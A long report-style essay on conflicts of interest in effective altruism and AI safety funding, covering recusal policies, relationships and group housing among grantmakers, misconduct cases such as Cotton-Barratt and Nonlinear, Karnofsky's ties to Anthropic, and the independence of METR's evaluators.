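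Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, uses a version of the same system. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), he promised "no vetoes or constraints" on evaluators' recommendations and set out no recusal rule. He relies mainly on competition as a safeguard. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, can usually read their reasoning and that of their critics, and can withdraw before the final commitment. Each evaluator receives 2% of the money donors direct through them, which rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust. They earn the same percentage on any grant, so the payment doesn't specifically reward them for favouring a friend.

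Competition will work only if donors find out about the ties. A donor who relies on an evaluator's judgment may spend as little as two or three hours on a round, and Habryka recommends about ten hours for those who don't trust someone already. Evaluators can limit who sees their assessments and use a pseudonym, although he expects this to reduce their funding. They may also ignore applications outside their field, which should make them better informed but probably means they know a larger share of the applicants. In 2020 Habryka wanted colleagues to veto grants that resulted from a conflict. On the new platform, colleagues can criticise such a grant but cannot stop another donor from making it.

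In a comment on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a reader welcomed Lightcone's decision to waive its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, but said the fees were never the main problem. The reader expected many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them because the field is so small, and considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. These ties would be easier to recognise if the platform required evaluators to disclose them to donors.

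### The 2017 ties under different rules

Public bodies and science funders have usually worried less about losing their experts to recusal. The US federal impartiality rule covers an official's whole household, although it is unclear whether 18 unrelated adults in a group house count as one. Cancer Research UK's *Conflicts of interest guidance for committee members and peer reviewers* lists relatives, business partners, and anyone in a supervisory relationship with the reviewer in the past five years. It also covers any relationship that would make a "reasonably-informed outsider" doubt the reviewer's objectivity. The Advanced Light Source, an American X-ray laboratory that scientists apply to use, expressly includes close friends in its *Proposal Review Conflict of Interest Policy*.

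A general test like Cancer Research UK's catches unusual relationships that nobody thought to list, but a list is easier to follow because a manager does not have to imagine what an outsider would think. The choice can determine whether a grantmaker must step aside, as the ties behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI show. The table applies each set of rules as if Holden Karnofsky had been subject to them. His fiancée, Daniela Amodei, did not yet work at OpenAI.

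| Rules | Housemates who worked at OpenAI | Fiancée | Fiancée's brother, Dario Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund draft, 2020 | Publish the tie, but no recusal | No direct conflict until she joined OpenAI | Not listed, except as a housemate |
| EA Funds interim policy, 2022 | Recusal by default | Recusal if the tie could bias his judgment of OpenAI | Recusal by default, as a housemate |
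| US federal impartiality rule | Covered as members of the household | Covered, but she had no job at OpenAI | Covered as a member of the household |
| Cancer Research UK | Not listed, but the outsider test probably applies | The outsider test may apply through her brother | Not yet a relative, but the outsider test probably applies |

These results require some interpretation because the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote with individual applicants in mind, while Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were employees of the applicant. Even when the federal rule covers a case, the official must also ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. Such doubt seems likely here because the two housemates were researchers at a laboratory whose research the grant was supposed to influence, whereas the employee in the federal example worked in human resources for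 the contractor.

Lists of relationships handle future brothers-in-law worst. If Dario Amodei had lived elsewhere, the 2020 draft would not clearly have covered him, since it mentioned close relatives without defining them and he was not yet related to Karnofsky. A commenter, Khorton, came close to fixing this by accident when suggesting "the partner or immediate family of your romantic partner" as a replacement for "metamour", which some readers found off-putting. That wording would have included a fiancée's brother and required the fund to publish the tie.

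The two policies from effective altruism funds lead to nearly opposite results. The 2020 draft would have let Karnofsky vote on the grant as long as the shared house was made public, so Open Philanthropy's disclosure would have satisfied the rule on housemates. The 2022 policy would by default have kept him out of the discussion and the vote, but would not have required anyone to disclose the house publicly. Neither would have required both recusal and public disclosure, which together would have answered most of the questions the OpenAI page left open.

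The case for recusal became stronger after the grant. By the time the three years of funding ended in 2020, Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and his wife worked there. Under CEA's general policy, either fact was enough for OpenAI to count as his own organisation, so he could not have proposed, voted on or argued for a renewal.

Recusal is also harder for the person in charge. Karnofsky could have recused himself in 2017, but the people left to decide would have worked for him and known about his friends and his fiancée. Sarah (2025), the head moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledged a similar problem in the forum's conflict policy. She works for CEA and planned to leave cases involving CEA to moderators who don't, but noted that she could always influence or veto their decisions. EA Funds' interim policy partly addressed this by saying that a fund chair with a conflict should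 ask the executive director or another fund's chair to oversee the grant, but it named nobody to do this for the executive director. At Open Philanthropy, the obvious people to oversee the grant in Karnofsky's place would have been Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money it was, or a board member with no ties to the house.

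## Dating, polyamory and living with a funder or employer

Recusal keeps a grantmaker's feelings for an applicant out of a decision, but the applicant may still depend on the grantmaker. Suppose a researcher is dating a grantmaker, rents a room in the same house and needs the grantmaker's fund to renew a grant. If the researcher ends the relationship, they may have to move out. They may also fear losing the grant, even if the grantmaker has promised to recuse themselves, because the grantmaker's colleagues will make the decision. An applicant who turns down a date with a grantmaker can have the same worry.

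### Power in a relationship

Julia Wise is a community liaison at CEA, and people in effective altruism can bring her complaints or ask her for advice. In *Power dynamics between people in EA* (2022), she described some obvious sources of power, such as deciding on grants or sitting on an organisation's board. Less obvious sources include having friends who make grants and listen to your opinions, or deciding who gets into an office, a retreat or a party. Junior people often feel, correctly, that senior people are judging them as possible grantees or employees, so "every lunch feels a bit like a job interview".

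The person with more power may not notice the pressure they put on the other. When Wise asks a community member for a favour, she doesn't feel that she is pulling rank, but they may agree to something that is more of a burden than she intended. She had the impression that people under about 25 found it especially hard to say they were uncomfortable.

People usually object to relationships between senior and junior colleagues because the junior partner might get money or a job that someone else deserved. Wise shared that concern, but she listed several ways the junior partner could lose out. They may not apply for funding because they don't want to seem to exploit the relationship. The senior partner may be so afraid of showing favouritism that they treat the junior one worse than a stranger. If the junior partner succeeds, other people may credit the relationship instead of the work. A junior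 partner who entered the relationship freely may still find it harder to set limits or leave.

Recusal does little about most of these problems, and it can add to them. If the grantmaker is the only person at the fund who understands the research, recusal leaves their partner's application to people who don't. An applicant whose partner works at Coefficient Giving would also give up a lot of potential funding by not applying there, since no other funder in the field is close to its size.

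Wise talked separately with two people who were considering a relationship. One worked at a main funder of the area where the other hoped to work. The funder's policy required its employee to step out of any decision about the other person. In case the junior person still felt unable to apply there, Wise offered to help them find other funders.

Such problems can also appear years later, because people in this field change jobs often. Wise knew two people who had each hired the other at different times. Two other colleagues had decided against a casual relationship, and were relieved they had when one later became the other's manager.

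In July 2023 Wise wrote separate guidance for grantmakers. She thought ordinary workplace policies, which deal with cases such as giving a contract to a brother's company, were a poor fit for someone whose whole social circle sees them as a source of money. She wanted funds to apply their rules to volunteers and regrantors (people who give away part of a larger funder's money) as well as to paid staff.

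Wise advised grantmakers not to ask out or date anyone they have funded, with a possible exception once some time has passed and one of the two has moved to a different role. If a grantmaker already has a serious relationship with an applicant, or starts one with a grantee, she said the grantmaker or the fund should tell that person that someone else will decide on their future applications. Wise wanted to remove any incentive to start or stay in a relationship for funding. Applicants usually can't see a recusal, so a partner who hasn't been told about it may assume that a breakup will end the grant.

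Handing a decision to someone else is easier for a large funder. If a fund has two grantmakers, the only other choice is a colleague who probably knows about the relationship and has to keep working with the grantmaker after it ends. The ban on dating grantees also starts only with the first grant, so it doesn't cover people who might apply later. In a small field, that could be almost anyone the grantmaker meets at work.

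Wise was more lenient about friends and housemates. She suggested that grantmakers disclose these ties but not necessarily step aside, which is close to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft and looser than EA Funds' 2022 policy. For private relationships, she thought a fund could let a grantmaker say only that they had a conflict, and appoint someone they could talk to confidentially about the details. She also wanted applicants to know the policy so they could tell if a grantmaker was breaking it.

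### How polyamory multiplies conflicts

Polyamory means having more than one romantic relationship at a time with the consent of everyone involved. Estimates of how common it is in effective altruism are little more than guesses. A former data scientist in the movement told TIME in 2023 that about 30% of its members were polyamorous. A polyamorous woman in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote anonymously in *Polyamory and dating in the EA community* that she had heard the figure there might be 60%, although she thought most people in the movement worldwide were not polyamorous.

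For a fund, the simplest consequence is that conflict rules cover more people. Suppose everyone has *k* partners, and a rule covers a grantmaker's partners and metamours (partners' other partners). Each of the *k* partners has *k* − 1 other partners. If none of these circles overlap, the rule reaches

*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) = *k*² people.

| Partners per person | Partners covered | Metamours covered | Total |
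|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The average number of metamours is higher if some people have many more partners than others. If half the people have one partner and half have three, the average number of partners is two, but the average number of metamours is three, compared with two if everyone had two partners. The average rises because each person with three partners connects three people who would otherwise have no tie.

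If a fund had five managers with three partners each, the rule would cover up to 45 people, compared with five if each manager had one partner. If all of them belonged to a field of 500 possible applicants, the rule would affect 9% of the field instead of 1%. The managers' circles would probably overlap, which would reduce the number of people covered. But one applicant may then have ties to several managers, and recusal could leave nobody to evaluate the application.

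Metamours (partners' partners) are harder to report than partners. A grantmaker has to know whom their partners are dating and tell the fund about people who may never have agreed to the disclosure. According to Wise, a few applicants have said that they were uncomfortable asking a metamour for funding.

Even so, large group houses can create more ties than polyamory does. Someone can have 17 housemates, almost twice the nine people in the last row of the table. The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 were an engagement and a shared house, and a policy could have covered both without a rule about metamours.

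### Arguments about polyamory itself

This arithmetic doesn't imply that polyamorous people are less honest or that their relationships are worse. Several women made a separate criticism to TIME, that the popularity of polyamory encouraged men, often men who controlled career opportunities, to recruit younger women into uncomfortable sexual relationships. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had moved to San Francisco and joined the movement's social life there, said that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous groups. When she declined, she recalled, they shamed or pressured her and described monogamy as less enlightened.

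Other critics argue that a network of relationships across a workplace can involve many of the people who would normally deal with a complaint, whereas an affair between two colleagues may cause one contained crisis.

Defenders answer that many people, including many women, happily consent to these relationships. They attribute the harm to pressure and unequal power, which also exist in monogamous relationships. Some add that a close platonic friendship can create as much loyalty as a romance, yet few people want employers to regulate friendships. Others object to employers making any rules about their staff's private lives. When Gopalakrishnan published her concerns on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022, one commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people.

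Survey results are some evidence that polyamory can work well for those who choose it. In *Highlights From The Comments On Polyamory*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that polyamorous respondents were about as happy with their partners, and as committed to them, as monogamous ones. People who were only slightly polyamorous did badly. The comparison includes only ongoing relationships, so it leaves out many people who had bad experiences. Average happiness is also little help in judging relationships between grantmakers and grantees.

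*Polyamory and dating in the EA community* defends polyamory but accepts part of the criticism. It estimates that polyamory is wrong for very roughly 60% of people or more. Polyamory is more common among senior and highly involved people, so newcomers can feel pressure to try it even when nobody intends this. Someone who mistreats a partner can also dismiss the partner's objections as being "bad at poly". The paper also notes that polyamory makes sex and romance possible in relationships where they otherwise might not be.

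That last point seems the strongest reason to think polyamory affects more than the number of conflicts. In a monogamous community, a married grantmaker is normally unavailable, so a junior researcher can assume the grantmaker's interest is purely professional. That assumption is less safe in a polyamorous community. But Wise's rule against dating grantees would address this without asking anyone to be monogamous. Couples can also set their own limits. The author and her partner have agreed not to date anyone the other works closely with or is very likely to.

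### TIME's 2023 investigation

Gopalakrishnan was one of seven women who told TIME in February 2023 that they had experienced misconduct in or around effective altruism, from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and by reviewing messages and documents from the time. Many of the women asked TIME not to name the men because they feared retaliation, and some pointed to the small number of people and organisations that controlled desirable jobs.

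One of the main cases concerned a San Francisco group house with no formal connection to effective altruism, although about a third of its residents were effective altruists and others were AI researchers. A man and a woman ran the house, signed the lease and handled the rent. In late 2021 the man's former girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran the house with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and asked him to step down. According to both women, the other residents then became hostile to her.

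The residents used a shared document to discuss how likely it was that they were living with someone who had done something terrible, and they called in a mediator. The two women said the mediator focused on the man's career and discouraged them from going to the police. The mediator told TIME that others had misrepresented her words, that she believed the women, and that involving the police could traumatise people again. The man denied both allegations. He said his former girlfriend had accused him only after a messy breakup, and that the other woman was using the accusations to control the house. He resigned as co-leader. Both women said they had gone to the police, who confirmed that two reports existed.

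In another dispute, the same mediator was dating the man whose behaviour she was helping to assess. She told TIME that she did not consider this an official mediation, although she had spoken to both sides and recommended what to do. This was a clear conflict of interest even if the mediator's advice was fair, because the complainant had good reason to doubt that her account would be given equal weight.

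Wise acknowledged to TIME that there had been harassment, but questioned whether the movement was responsible for it. She argued that every large group has such problems and that leaders cannot control everyone who attends an event. She had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and others about more serious behaviour. The women thought the movement's moral ambitions and how closely it mixed work, housing and sex made the problem particularly bad.

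TIME's individual accounts are fairly well supported, but they don't show whether misconduct is more common in effective altruism than elsewhere. They are mostly about jobs, introductions and status, and none describes a grantmaker exchanging a grant for a relationship. They are still relevant to funding because they suggest why someone might keep quiet about a person who could influence their next grant.

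### Owen Cotton-Barratt and Effective Ventures

One woman told TIME that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She was surprised to learn she would stay at his home, and said he made a sexual remark to her about preparing for her arrival. TIME did not name him, but on 20 February 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt said he was the man. He had just resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, one of two linked charities that then housed CEA and other projects.

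Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* that the incident had happened more than five years earlier, before he joined the board in 2020, and that he had left the board on 11 February. He also gave up his roles with the event venue Wytham Abbey and with a conference on existential risk.

Cotton-Barratt apologised. He described the woman as a friend with whom he had been experimenting with unusual frankness. He said he had suggested her as a candidate but did not work for the organisation interviewing her and had no part in its decision. He accepted that he had held significant power, which he had barely noticed and she had felt strongly. He also reported four other occasions when he had told someone he was attracted to them and regretted it. For the time being, he stopped recommending people or projects for funding and introducing people to funders.

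Wise's friendship with Cotton-Barratt complicated the complaint. The woman had told Wise about him in 2021, and Wise had spoken to him and some of his colleagues. In a comment under the statement by Zabel and colleagues, Wise said that she and Cotton-Barratt were friends, though not close ones, and that their families had spent time together. She had told the woman this, and they went ahead because they could not think of a better option. Wise later wrote her post on power dynamics partly because of the case. Looking back, she thought she had paid too little attention to his board seat and his influence over other people's funding and careers.

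Wise also had a professional conflict. Cotton-Barratt sat on the board of the charity that employed Wise through CEA, so she was handling a complaint about someone with authority over her employer. Another forum member pointed this out and suggested that such cases go to someone outside the organisation.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In January 2024, Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* announced the conclusions of its British and American boards:

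- Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and several of them were upset by it.
- He continued some of this behaviour after Wise told him that it was inappropriate. In at least one case, he kept making unwanted contact after someone had asked him to stop.
- He recused himself in at least one professional matter but did not consistently acknowledge other possible conflicts.
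- It was hard for some of the women to avoid him, including one who was staying at his house.

The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from the charities' events, jobs and workspaces for two years from the date of his resignation. They also required him to complete training before he returned. During the ban, any grant application he made to their projects had to go to the boards, who could veto it. Cotton-Barratt replied that the overall picture was broadly accurate, that his actions had been wrong and harmful, and that he would follow the restrictions. He was confused by the finding about repeated unwanted contact.

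The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response. They criticised the lack of any formal way to hand the case to a colleague, and said the appearance of bias had undermined her work. They thought her team's mistakes were important but not serious enough for suspension or dismissal. Wise apologised, and said she should have asked the women's permission to get a second opinion or pass the case on.

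Effective Ventures withheld many details to protect the women's anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how the boards weighed the evidence. Forum members disagreed about the result. One who had found Cotton-Barratt helpful in a manipulative situation thought his behaviour was clumsy rather than predatory. Another replied that praising him in this discussion would discourage women from complaining. Whatever his intentions, a woman who wanted help with her career could not easily tell whether he would take a refusal badly.

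### Living and travelling with Nonlinear

For several months in 2021 and 2022, two employees of Nonlinear lived with its founders, Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, and Spartz's brother Drew as the group travelled from country to country. Woods and Spartz founded the small organisation in 2021 to support effective altruist projects, including some on AI safety. Spartz paid for most of it himself, but AI safety funders also contributed. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $599,000 and Open Philanthropy gave it $15,000.

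In September 2023 Ben Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which reported complaints from two people who had worked for Nonlinear, whom he called Alice and Chloe. Pace worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist website LessWrong, and had spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. Alice and Chloe received $1,000 a month, along with rent, food and travel, and the money came from Nonlinear co-founder Emerson Spartz personally. They told Pace that they had felt financially and socially dependent on the founders, who had refused to let them live in separate rented homes. They also told him that they feared retaliation for speaking out. Pace warned readers that he had searched mainly for negative information.

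Alice, who was polyamorous, had a casual relationship with Drew. According to Pace, Alice and Chloe reported that Woods told Alice she would probably have to become monogamous or leave, and that Woods grew colder towards her when she stayed polyamorous. Woods had reason to worry about an employee dating her co-founder's brother in a house they all shared. But Alice had no independent manager to take the problem to, and the people affected by the relationship also controlled her work and her home.

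In December 2023 Nonlinear replied with more than 200 pages of evidence and called the accusations "almost entirely false, misleading, or catastrophizing normal things". It said the pay and expenses together were worth about $70,000 a year, and that Alice later chose her own cash salary of $72,000. Nonlinear also said that Alice lived elsewhere for two of her four months, and that Chloe's boyfriend lived with the group for two of Chloe's five months. It accused Pace of refusing to look at evidence it had offered him before he published. TracingWoodgrains (2023) also criticised the investigation in *Effective Aspersions*, and argued that proper checking with Nonlinear would have prevented some false claims.

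The blogger Ozy Brennan read both sides' documents and found errors in each. Pace had made at least three factual mistakes and had misleadingly written that the employees could not live apart from the founders, when Alice had done so. Woods had repeatedly put paraphrases in quotation marks and made her critics' claims sound more extreme than they were. But Brennan thought the two sides agreed on the general outline of what happened and disagreed mostly about whether it was bad.

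Brennan's main criticism was that Alice and Chloe were employees, friends, housemates and mentees of the same people. As a mentor, Woods advised Alice on whom to spend time with, and as a housemate she could see whether Alice followed the advice. When Alice said she was worried about money, Woods treated this as anxiety and suggested other ways to think about it. That might be reasonable from a friend, but Woods also helped decide what Alice earned. Group trips were supposed to be a benefit of Chloe's job, but arranging them was also part of her work as an assistant.

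This criticism applies even if the most disputed allegations are false and the founders meant well and paid everything they had promised, because an employee who objected to one part of the arrangement risked losing all of it. Nonlinear defended its informality as normal for a tiny start-up and said many people would have loved the travel and the company. But the founders stopped living with employees, made all staff remote and dropped this form of pay.

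### FTX in the Bahamas

Alice also had a connection to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Pace wrote that Nonlinear had raised money from FTX for a project Alice was developing. While with Nonlinear, she lived for at least a few weeks in condominiums in the Bahamas that FTX made available to effective altruists. Nonlinear said dozens of people could confirm her stay. Neither side suggested that the housing had influenced the funding, but people may find it awkward to criticise a donor who is housing them.

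Bankman-Fried shared a penthouse in the Bahamas with several senior people from FTX and Alameda Research, the trading firm he had also founded. One of them was Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive. TIME noted reports that she and Bankman-Fried had at times been romantically involved, and she confirmed the relationship when she testified at his 2023 fraud trial, which ended in his conviction.

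Alameda was supposed to trade on FTX like any other customer, but it used billions of dollars of other customers' money. The two firms' leaders shared a home and had a romantic relationship, which would have worried any outside director because each firm needed someone willing to refuse the other. These ties may not have made much difference, though, because Bankman-Fried owned most of both companies and had strong financial reasons to let Alameda use the money anyway.

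The FTX Future Fund began giving away FTX money in February 2022 and quickly became a significant funder of AI safety. Its staff resigned when the exchange collapsed. Little is publicly known about its conflict rules, or about how it handled grants to its grantmakers' friends, partners and housemates. The penthouse housed people who ran the companies that supplied the money, so it is not evidence that the grantmakers had such ties to grantees.

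The professional overlaps are better documented. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, and Will MacAskill, who advised it, were also on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that had received FTX money. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the charity after FTX's collapse. Effective Ventures (2024) reported that the commission had found no wrongdoing, that the trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" to protect the charity, and that they had introduced stronger governance frameworks.

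### Changes since 2023

After the Cotton-Barratt investigation, the boards of Effective Ventures ordered CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people in the movement, to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to alert senior people. The boards also began checking with the team before appointing new directors. Wise said that caseworkers now consulted one another on difficult cases, particularly those involving influential people, and could more easily hand off a case about a friend. The team was developing a way to get independent opinions on complaints about anyone with power over it.

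Effective Ventures was already separating from its projects, and its boards warned that these changes would bind a project only while it remained part of the organisation. Each new organisation would set its own rules without having seen the full investigation.

A later case at CEA suggests that written rules are not enough. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), a former employee described how a colleague circulated a document about her private life, including a sexual assault unrelated to work. Several senior people, including the chief executive, received it, and nobody acted for about nine months. One outside review found that this was harassment. After she resigned and appealed, a second found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

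CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and acknowledged serious mistakes. He said managers had focused on the colleague's own workplace complaints, which were the main subject of the document. By then, the colleague had left, and CEA had hired an experienced human resources manager and introduced a policy on "professional and personal interactions". The former employee welcomed the new manager but found the policy ineffective. She pointed out that CEA had already updated its harassment rules after an earlier case, and that some of the people who were supposed to receive reports had been sent the document directly. The case involved no grant or romantic relationship, but it matters for funding because CEA has run EA Funds since July 2025.

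There are still few rules about dating itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our writing & resources* still lists Wise's post on power dynamics, but that post and her guidance against dating grantees are only advice. The published policies of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds mostly cover who decides on a grant, not whom a grantmaker may date. EA Funds' interim policy let managers keep the kind of relationship private. A fund chair might therefore replace a manager for one vote without learning that the manager was dating a grantee, and so might not know to tell the grantee that someone else would decide on the next application.

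## Ties between AI company staff and those who fund or evaluate safety work

Rules about dating mostly concern what a grantmaker can do for a partner who wants a grant or a job. A partner who works at an AI company creates another conflict of interest. These companies pay a large part of their staff's wages in shares, so the grantmaker's household gains or loses money with the company even if the partner never applies to the fund.

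### When a partner owns shares

A grant can affect an AI company's value even if the company doesn't receive the money. For example, a funder may support a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, or an outside evaluator whose findings investors will read. US federal officials generally may not work on a matter that would affect the value of their spouse's shares, but private funders set their own rules.

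Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Anthropic's market value was close to $1 trillion in late November 2026, so a 0.1% stake would be worth about $1 billion. If a grantmaker's spouse owned that much and had promised to donate 80% of it, a strict new law that cut the share price by 5% would cost the household $50 million, of which it had meant to keep $10 million and donate $40 million.

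| What the grantmaker does | Increase in the chance of the law | Expected loss to the household | Part it meant to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds a small campaign group | 0.1 percentage points | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Leaves to advise a government | 2 percentage points | $1 million | $200,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why leaving a grantmaking job may not reduce a conflict of interest. The household's stake in a decision depends on how much the person can affect the company's future, and a policy adviser may affect it more than a grantmaker does. The pledge reduces the private part of the loss by four-fifths, but a couple who expect their donations to do a lot of good may still hate to see those donations shrink.

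### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky was still helping to run Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest funder, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its president. This was a stronger tie than those surrounding the 2017 OpenAI grant. Karnofsky later wrote that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In early 2023 he took leave from Open Philanthropy to explore working directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards that companies would enforce on themselves, possibly followed by government regulation. A reader asked him how he would handle his conflict of interest. The reader said that AI companies can easily design self-regulation to look helpful and so avoid stricter laws, and that people with conflicts usually deceive themselves before they deceive anyone else.

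Karnofsky answered that his wife had made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He regularly mentioned the marriage at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice without formal powers, or stop working on standards altogether. He added that a lot of advice on standards would come from AI companies' own employees, who had a more direct conflict than he did and couldn't sensibly be excluded. That is reasonable as far as discussion goes, but people expect an Anthropic employee to see things Anthropic's way, and they might not expect it of someone from a charitable funder unless he told them about the conflict.

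In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He said that his marriage was part of the reason, and that Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were less ambiguous. In his new job he had no authority over grants or other significant resources except his own time.

This is Karnofsky's clearest account of stepping back, and it covers every grant from then on, but it gives less information about 2021 to 2023. In these statements he was open about the marriage and the shares, but he did not name any grant he had stayed out of or explain who decided when a grant might affect Anthropic. His remark about ambiguity suggests that his part in such decisions had been unclear.

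Another reader thought the move made things worse. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who would personally lose the most money if governments paused AI, noted that he now hoped to influence national policy, and asked whether he was trying to turn the equity into cash. Karnofsky said his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of it. He said that the decision was hers, and that the shares had important voting rights, so giving them up might affect how Anthropic was run. He also doubted that selling would help much, because he could not claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she owned none of it.

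He is right that the marriage would remain a conflict without the shares, but the shares add to it by giving the household a reason to care about Anthropic's price as well as its reputation. The argument about voting rights is probably weaker since Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate trust elects most of the board. The special share has no economic rights, so a founder might now be able to sell ordinary shares without weakening the founders' control, unless their agreement links the two. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, which gives her influence that doesn't depend on her ordinary shares.

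Karnofsky's best defence was that his advice went against his interests. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's equity if it had any effect. Readers can check this claim against his proposals, unlike a promise to be objective. But that check could miss a subtler bias, since someone may sincerely favour a rule that costs AI companies a little and still find more faults than they otherwise would in one that costs them a lot.

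Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, so anyone who hears his views on AI policy now knows where he works. The move created a small new problem for Coefficient Giving, where he was chief executive, because its grants can affect his new employer. Coefficient Giving requires its grant investigators to report professional mentors, so any investigator he mentored would have to report him.

### Taking a job at an AI company

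In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described a similar move. He had worked full time at Open Philanthropy since early 2019 and eventually led a team that studied how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He had written at length about AI systems that seek power or deceive the people training them. He would now work on this problem at Anthropic, which was building the kind of systems that worried him. His job was to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, including the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

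Carlsmith was mainly a researcher at Open Philanthropy, so his move is weak evidence about its grants. A grantmaker's move to an AI company would matter more, because a grantmaker who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to be gentle with it before leaving, and perhaps to avoid funding its harshest critics. Coefficient Giving's list of reportable ties includes past employers but not future ones, so an investigator discussing a job with an AI company would have to report those discussions under the catch-all category of other interests.

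A commenter asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking Anthropic shares, since his work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing the next Claude was unsafe. He agreed that the conflict was real, because shares could bias an employee's judgment or make even an unbiased employee's interests differ from everybody else's. But he was unwilling to turn down so much money casually. He could donate it, pay for his own projects, help his family or use it to leave a job more freely. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the work better. He also noted that employees without shares may keep quiet to protect their salaries.

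Carlsmith raised alternatives that would apply to other staff too. An AI company could pay all its staff, or just its safety staff, in cash instead of shares while keeping their total pay the same. If safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable. Researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose to work on capabilities instead. Cash of equal value would avoid most of this problem, although safety staff would still miss out if the shares rose.

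### METR's test for conflicts

If the people who judge risks inside a company own shares in it, outsiders have good reason to want a second opinion. One of the main groups offering one is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which means first that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

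METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, alongside some AI company staff. Gyges quoted this admission in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argued that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. However, METR described its staff's social ties only in general terms and did not describe any individual's housing or romantic relationships.

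*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test for such cases from METR's conflict policy. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on an assessment, along with what those people contributed. It then considers whether a reasonable person unconnected to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of this. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and that its reports on companies disclose any that remain.

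The test resembles the US federal standard for officials and has similar strengths. It can cover a housemate, a former partner or an old friend as easily as a shareholder, without a rule for how many hours a month make a close friendship. It also takes account of what each person did. A reader may care much more if an Anthropic manager's friend wrote the conclusions than if someone with a friend at Anthropic checked the graphs.

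The result of a reasonable-person test depends heavily on who imagines the reasonable person. METR's staff may be so used to having friends at AI companies that they underestimate how this looks to outsiders. METR could check this fairly easily by showing the written details to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. METR promises to disclose only the conflicts it could not mitigate, so readers cannot tell how often it found a conflict and dealt with it privately.

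### The evaluator in job talks

One conflict became public in November 2026. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source was METR's own disclosures to its readers.

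Bak-Coleman objected to the standard METR had used. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, publishes this standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question about whether any staff simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor. METR recorded "No", which was literally correct, but the same answer would be correct for someone who had left the company a month earlier or had just finished a consulting contract. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

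Bak-Coleman gave the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. The report's checklist omits his recent job at OpenAI. A former employee may be harder on a company than an outsider would be, and will know more about it. Readers can weigh these factors only if they know about the job.

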